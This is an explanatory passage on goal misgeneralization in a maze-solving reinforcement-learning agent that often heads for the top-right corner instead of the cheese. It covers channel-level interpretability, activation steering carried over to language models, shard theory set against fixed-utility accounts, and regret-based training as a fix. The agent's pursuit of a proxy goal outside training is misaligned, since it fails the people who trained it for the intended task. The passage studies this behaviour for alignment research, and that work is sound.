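A later study, Jan Betley's *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), started from the other end of the n=5 network, at the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that produce action probabilities. Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second. In other mazes, too, a high total usually meant that the way to the cheese was up.

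To see what happens when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, Betley collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse was at the decision square and the total for channel 121 was above 30. The cheese was inside the training region in 1,000 of these mazes and outside it in the other 1,000.

| | Cheese in top-right 5×5 | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse's likeliest route goes up | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |

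The mouse nearly always went up in both groups. But when the cheese was outside the training region, going up usually led toward the top-right corner rather than the cheese. The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel indicated the way to the cheese, which is consistent with the regressions, where corner distance was also important. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern for "go right". Betley cautions that the decision square was on average closer to both destinations in the first group, which may explain some of the difference.

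Betley then tested whether the channel causes the upward moves. In 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the unmodified mouse found the cheese 40% of the time, compared with 52% when channel 121 was set to zero. The change helped in 15.7% of mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

This is good evidence that high values in channel 121 push the mouse upwards, but weaker evidence that goal misgeneralization happens in that channel. Betley chose mazes in which going up is rarely useful, so weakening any upward push should help there. The push is also only one of many influences on the mouse. When Betley set 16 apparently important channels to zero in one maze, the mouse's probabilities changed a lot but it still went to the cheese. Betley did not consider this a good test, because some of those channels are never near zero in normal operation.

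Channel 55 marks a place halfway through the network, whereas channel 121, at the end of the convolutional layers, seems to favour a move, whether that move leads to the cheese or the corner. The competition between the two destinations must therefore be at least partly over by then. Between these two points, the network has to combine locations with the layout of the walls to find a direction, and neither study explains how it does so. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) identified features for walls and pathways in a maze-trained network that was also biased towards the top-right corner. Such features are presumably part of the unexplained step.

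### An agent with several targets

The n=5 network had only one kind of object to find, which may be why some of its channels are devoted to that object. A later experiment used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and then a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. When researchers put each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all of them, at different overall levels.

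The activation level also affected which object the agent pursued. In a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any object, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. This is probably because activations in this network are strongly negative around objects still to be collected and rise towards zero after each pickup, so a general increase resembles a later stage of the game. Steering with differences between activations, as in the maze work, was much less effective.

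Such networks therefore do not always represent their targets in dedicated channels. The two networks vary in size and training as well as in number of targets, so any of these could explain this difference. Training a full-sized network on Heist would help to separate these explanations.

### From mazes to language models

The cheese vector led Turner to conjecture that simply adding or subtracting activations could change important properties of many models, including language models. In January 2023, having seen the vector work in only a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that this would work for the values of language models. That May, he and several colleagues published a method for steering GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. The method takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting texts and adds it while the model writes. Researchers had extended the approach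 to Meta's Llama 2 by January 2024. Subramani and colleagues had already used steering vectors to change the style of sentences in 2022. Activation steering reached a wider public in 2024 with Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot altered to be fixated on the bridge. Turner then argued that the maze and GPT-2 work deserved more credit for the growth of the field. The technique has since become an established research tool, but the Heist results show that a vector that works in one network may steer another poorly.

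## Does the behaviour favour shard theory over a single fixed goal?

Grietzer and Turner concluded that the mouse's behaviour is easier to describe with shard theory than with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. They thought it clear that no reasonable utility function would match the mouse perfectly. The dispute is about which kind of description approximates its behaviour best.

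### Shard theory

Shard theory began as an account of human values. According to Turner's website, it dates to early 2022, when he and Quintin Pope came to think that the classical arguments about AI alignment had serious flaws. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so that they influence later decisions in ways that depend on the situation. The *Shard Theory* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, applies the same idea to artificial networks, where shards are computations that steer behaviour.

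One reader of the companion post did not see how the maze work related to shard theory. Turner replied that, under the theory, agents like the maze-solving mouse should have several goals that depend on context, and past rewards should indicate which goals a given situation will activate. Each goal should also consist of smaller circuits that researchers can alter separately. In training, when moves towards the cheese brought reward, the cheese was mostly near both the mouse and the corner. The cheese's closeness to either should therefore strengthen the mouse's pursuit of it.

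Beren Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) pointed out that the theory also assumes a network's circuits are fairly separate. On the alternative "one-big-circuit" view, each reward slightly changes every part of the network, and there are no distinct shards. Statistics on where the mouse goes cannot distinguish these views, because either kind of network could respond to context. The cheese-tracking channels are some evidence of separate parts, but they also carry other information.

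### Predictions recorded before the results

Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* about ten days before the companion post and asked readers to estimate what the team would find. The team had already finished its first round of experiments. Its members had recorded their own predictions along the way and promised to publish them later. According to the companion post, shard theory had led the team to predict an effect of Euclidean distance to the cheese. An outsider can't check this from the predictions post, because it doesn't include the team's predictions.

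In the public answers, one reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right square in a straight line. The reader gave 70% for the cheese's straight-line closeness to the decision square, but only 35% for closeness between the decision square and the corner. These estimates fit the later regressions well.

Another reader, who had talked with the team and might have picked up hints, expected Euclidean distance to the cheese to matter instead of distance through the maze. This reader reasoned from the network's convolutional design, which makes it easy for the network to learn a rule about nearby cheese and apply it anywhere in the image. The prediction can therefore be reached without shard theory.

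Four readers also put the chance that the network planned towards a single objective at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Most thought a single objective unlikely, but only one thought the network probably had several contextually activated goals. Two favoured "something else weirder", at 70% and 99%. The reader who said 99% gave no figure for contextual goals because it would depend on the definition.

### The discounting argument

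Suppose an agent assigns a fixed value $C$ to the cheese and a fixed value $K$ to the corner, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ per step. At a decision square $a$ steps from the cheese and $b$ steps from the corner, it prefers the cheese when:

$$\gamma^a C > \gamma^b K, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a-b < \frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth 9.04 at 10 steps and 8.18 at 20, whatever the straight-line distance. If straight-line distance affects the mouse's choice when both path lengths are held fixed, the mouse is not maximizing discounted reward.

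With the other distances held fixed, the two accounts agree about the first row below but make different predictions about the remaining three:

| Greater distance | Fixed values and discounting | Shard theory | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, decision square to cheese | Less cheese | Less cheese | Less cheese |
| Decision square to corner | More cheese (if measured in steps) | Less cheese | More cheese |
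| Euclidean, decision square to cheese | No effect | Less cheese | Less cheese, weak evidence |
| Euclidean, cheese to corner | No effect | Less cheese | Less cheese, strong evidence |

An agent that discounts future reward would produce the positive weight in the second row, and a commenter on the companion post had expected it for a similar reason. This weight, which Team Shard set aside as an artefact, is therefore the feature that most favours the simpler account.

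The discounting account does not easily explain the first row, however. At the discount factor used in training, 0.999, an agent that valued the cheese 10% more than the corner would walk up to 95 extra steps for it. Few mazes would contain a detour long enough to change its choice. To produce its mixed behaviour, the mouse would have to value the two almost equally or discount much more steeply than its training did. Random straying on long routes may explain part of the measured effect.

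### If only corner distance is secure

Corner distance is also a straight-line distance, so the case against fixed values does not depend on the weakly supported effect of Euclidean distance to the cheese. One of the April regressions included the step distances from the decision square to the cheese and from the cheese to the corner, which together determine the lengths of both walks that a discounting agent would compare. Corner distance still had by far the largest weight. Unless maze size or a curved relationship produced that weight, the mouse does not value all cheese equally.

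The agent could still have a single fixed goal in which cheese is worth more near the corner. The distance from the cheese to the corner is the same wherever the mouse stands, so the agent's preferences would not shift as it moved. An effect of the Euclidean distance from the mouse to the cheese would be harder to reconcile with a fixed goal, because that distance changes with every move and does not affect the outcome once the length of the walk is fixed. This effect would count most against a fixed goal, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

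Grietzer and Turner partly anticipated this reply. They suspected that a consistent utility function for the mouse would need a strange mixture of maze properties, and that shards would describe the same behaviour more compactly. They did not test this claim about simplicity by fitting a shard model and a utility model to the mazes and comparing them.

### A rival with a simple utility function

Team Shard proposed a utility function that might explain the two well-supported effects. Under this function, the agent gains value on each turn from being close to the top-right corner, and gains more if it shares a square with the cheese. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

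For example, suppose the agent gets $1/(1+d)$ per turn at distance $d$ from the corner, plus 0.8 per turn on the cheese square. Waiting at the corner is worth 1 per turn. Waiting on cheese two squares from the corner is worth about 1.13, so the agent prefers the cheese. If the cheese is ten squares from the corner, waiting on it is worth about 0.89, so the agent prefers the corner.

With discounting, step distance also matters, because a longer walk delays the payoff. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the corner 10 steps away, the agent would walk up to 22 steps to cheese near the corner, not counting any value it gains on the way. This depends on the agent not knowing that taking the cheese ends the game. If it knew, taking the cheese would mean giving up all the value it could have gained by staying near the corner.

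Grietzer and Turner were somewhat sceptical that such a model would hold up against detailed predictions, but thought it deserved a fair test. The possibility of such a model already means that an effect of corner distance alone does not establish that the mouse has several goals.

### One decision per maze

Grietzer and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning its priorities within a single maze depend on where it is. A fixed utility function with ordinary discounting would not allow this. But their statistics cover only one decision in each maze, so they cannot show whether the mouse would have chosen differently a few squares later. An agent with shifting priorities and an agent with one strange but stable goal could produce the same data. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest looking at the arrow plots, which cover every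 square.

The mazes allow a fairly clean test of whether the agent's values are stable. They have no loops, so each step from the decision square towards the cheese brings the cheese one step closer and puts the corner one step farther away. An agent with stable values that chose the cheese at the decision square should therefore favour the cheese even more after each step. If the arrows point towards the cheese at the decision square but back towards the corner farther along the same corridor, the agent's priorities have shifted.

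The reverse pattern would not be evidence of a shift, because a consistent agent can head for the corner from the decision square but for the cheese from a square much closer to the cheese. The maze in which the mouse leaves for the corner when it is three squares from the cheese shows inconsistency only if the mouse would have headed for the cheese from farther away.

### Mazes without walls

A later study of the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), used arrow plots in 15×15 mazes with all the inner walls removed. With no cheese present, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only near the edges and corners of the map. In the middle, its moves had no clear direction. An agent that valued being near the corner should head there from every square, so this result counts against the rival utility function. It counts equally against a simple "go to the corner" shard.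 But an empty room is very unlike the training levels, and the mouse may not have known how to act there.

Adding cheese changed the arrows mainly in the area around it, whether the cheese was in a corner or near the centre. The study presents this as support for contextual activation and for the Euclidean effect in the companion post. The evidence for the Euclidean effect is weak, because walking distance and straight-line distance rise together in a room without walls. A discounting agent that also wanted something else could respond mainly to nearby cheese too.

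The study's internal measurements are more informative. The author trained probes, simple statistical models, to detect from the network's activations whether cheese was present. The author expected them to fail in later layers when the mouse was far from the cheese, as they would if the network dropped the information once it was irrelevant. Instead, the probes were perfect in most layers and about 90% accurate at the final layer that determines the moves.

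The cheese's effect on the activations was less uniform. In one test, the author kept the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away along the diagonal. Adding the cheese changed the later layers most when the mouse was next to it, and the change was much smaller at about four squares. Distant cheese therefore still affects the activations but has little influence on the mouse's moves. This fits a shard that is present but weakly active, but it also fits any other mechanism that reduces the cheese's effect with distance. The author notes that the experiments do not establish causes.

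### Did training select a goal that maximizes reward?

In a comment on the companion post, Turner used the n=5 network to argue against the common view that reinforcement learning selects policies that maximize reward, and that the network's built-in tendencies only break ties between them. This view works for an agent trained with cheese always in the corner square, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward.

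It does not work so easily for the n=5 network. Going to the top-right 5×5 region does not maximize reward, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it gets there. Turner argued that if reward took strict priority, the agent should have learned to go to the cheese every time. He concluded that it had learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward if pursued alone, and that this refuted the most confident versions of the view.

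A commenter asked whether anyone assumes that reward comes first and everything else only breaks ties. If that were true, the commenter argued, training would nearly always produce networks that memorized their training data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that. Turner's argument refutes this extreme view, but few people seem to hold it.

The argument also does not show that the network has several goals. A policy of going to the top-right region and then to the cheese earns full reward in training and fails elsewhere. One could call this two goals or one two-stage plan, and the training results alone do not favour either description. However, the mouse also goes to some cheese outside the region, which a strict version of the plan would not explain.

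### Would a stronger learner simply find the cheese?

The main critic in the comments on the April post thought shards might be a feature of weak agents. The critic argued that as performance improves, it should become simpler and more accurate to describe the agent as seeking cheese by anticipating the consequences of its actions. The critic expected this to happen at or below human-level ability, and not only in mazes. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He thought shards described both GPT-4 and humans better, and added that an agent made of shards can still choose actions by their expected consequences. Such an agent has no single objective that stays the same in every situation.

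The critic proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to predict the environment, another to estimate future reward and a third to act. Both sides expected it to master the training mazes faster. They differed on how often it would get cheese placed anywhere in the maze, compared with 69% for the n=5 network in the March data:

| Result in test mazes | The critic | Turner |
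|---|---|---|
| Cheese more than 90% of the time | Even odds | Would be "somewhat surprised" |
| Cheese more than 99% of the time | 20% | Would be "very surprised" |

Turner gave no numerical odds. He expected the cheese vector to work on such an agent if its network had the same design, and thought that redirecting the agent through single channels would probably work too. He made an exception for an agent that used its predictions to plan while acting. The critic replied that DreamerV3 does no hand-coded search while acting, although its acting network does receive information from its predictive network.

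The critic also proposed varying the training. The critic expected the agent to find the cheese nearly always, wherever it was, if the cheese could appear during training in a square region at the top right or another at the bottom right. Turner doubted that many slight changes would have this effect, but he agreed that training with 25 cheese positions scattered across the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a "global cheese-shard".

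That concession makes the bet less useful as a test of shard theory. If varied training produced an agent that simply found the cheese, the critic could say it had one goal, and Turner could say that one shard had become active everywhere. The failures might be more revealing, and the critic asked where an agent trained on two regions would go when it missed the cheese. Turner's first guess was far to the right, either high or low, but the theory did not give a firm prediction. He did not know whether the agent would have a general tendency to go right, a separate shard for each corner, or something else.

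### Changing the training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use DreamerV3, but their experiments bear on the proposal to vary the training. They kept proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that had trained the mouse, and changed how often the agent saw each level. Their method uses regret, the gap between what a policy $\pi$ earns in a level $\theta$ and what the best policy would earn there:

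$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores cheese unless it is in the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Ordinary training may include too few of these levels to change the agent's behaviour. Regret-based training stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. A more advanced version also makes altered copies of them.

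The researchers proved that this would work if the optimization were good enough. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the possible levels, so it cannot do much worse than the best policy after the cheese moves.

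In their "cheese in the corner" game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of training levels had the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest method calculated the best possible return in each level exactly, instead of estimating it from past attempts, and it succeeded even when only one level in 100,000 had the cheese elsewhere. With no such levels, it could succeed only if it was allowed to move the cheese when it altered a level.

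Another experiment was closer to the n=5 setup. The researchers confined the cheese in these less common levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Ordinary training gave poor results for every region size. Regret-based training worked in some cases, even though the agent had not seen cheese outside the region during training.

These results support the critic's view that a change in training can largely remove the trips to the corner. Reinforcement learning with this algorithm therefore does not inevitably produce the original mouse's behaviour. But the games differ from the original in several ways, including randomly placed walls and starting positions, so the 1% and 10% thresholds may not apply to the original.

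The improved agents did not always find the cheese either. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more advanced methods could generally handle more of the positions, but some still did badly when the cheese was in certain places.
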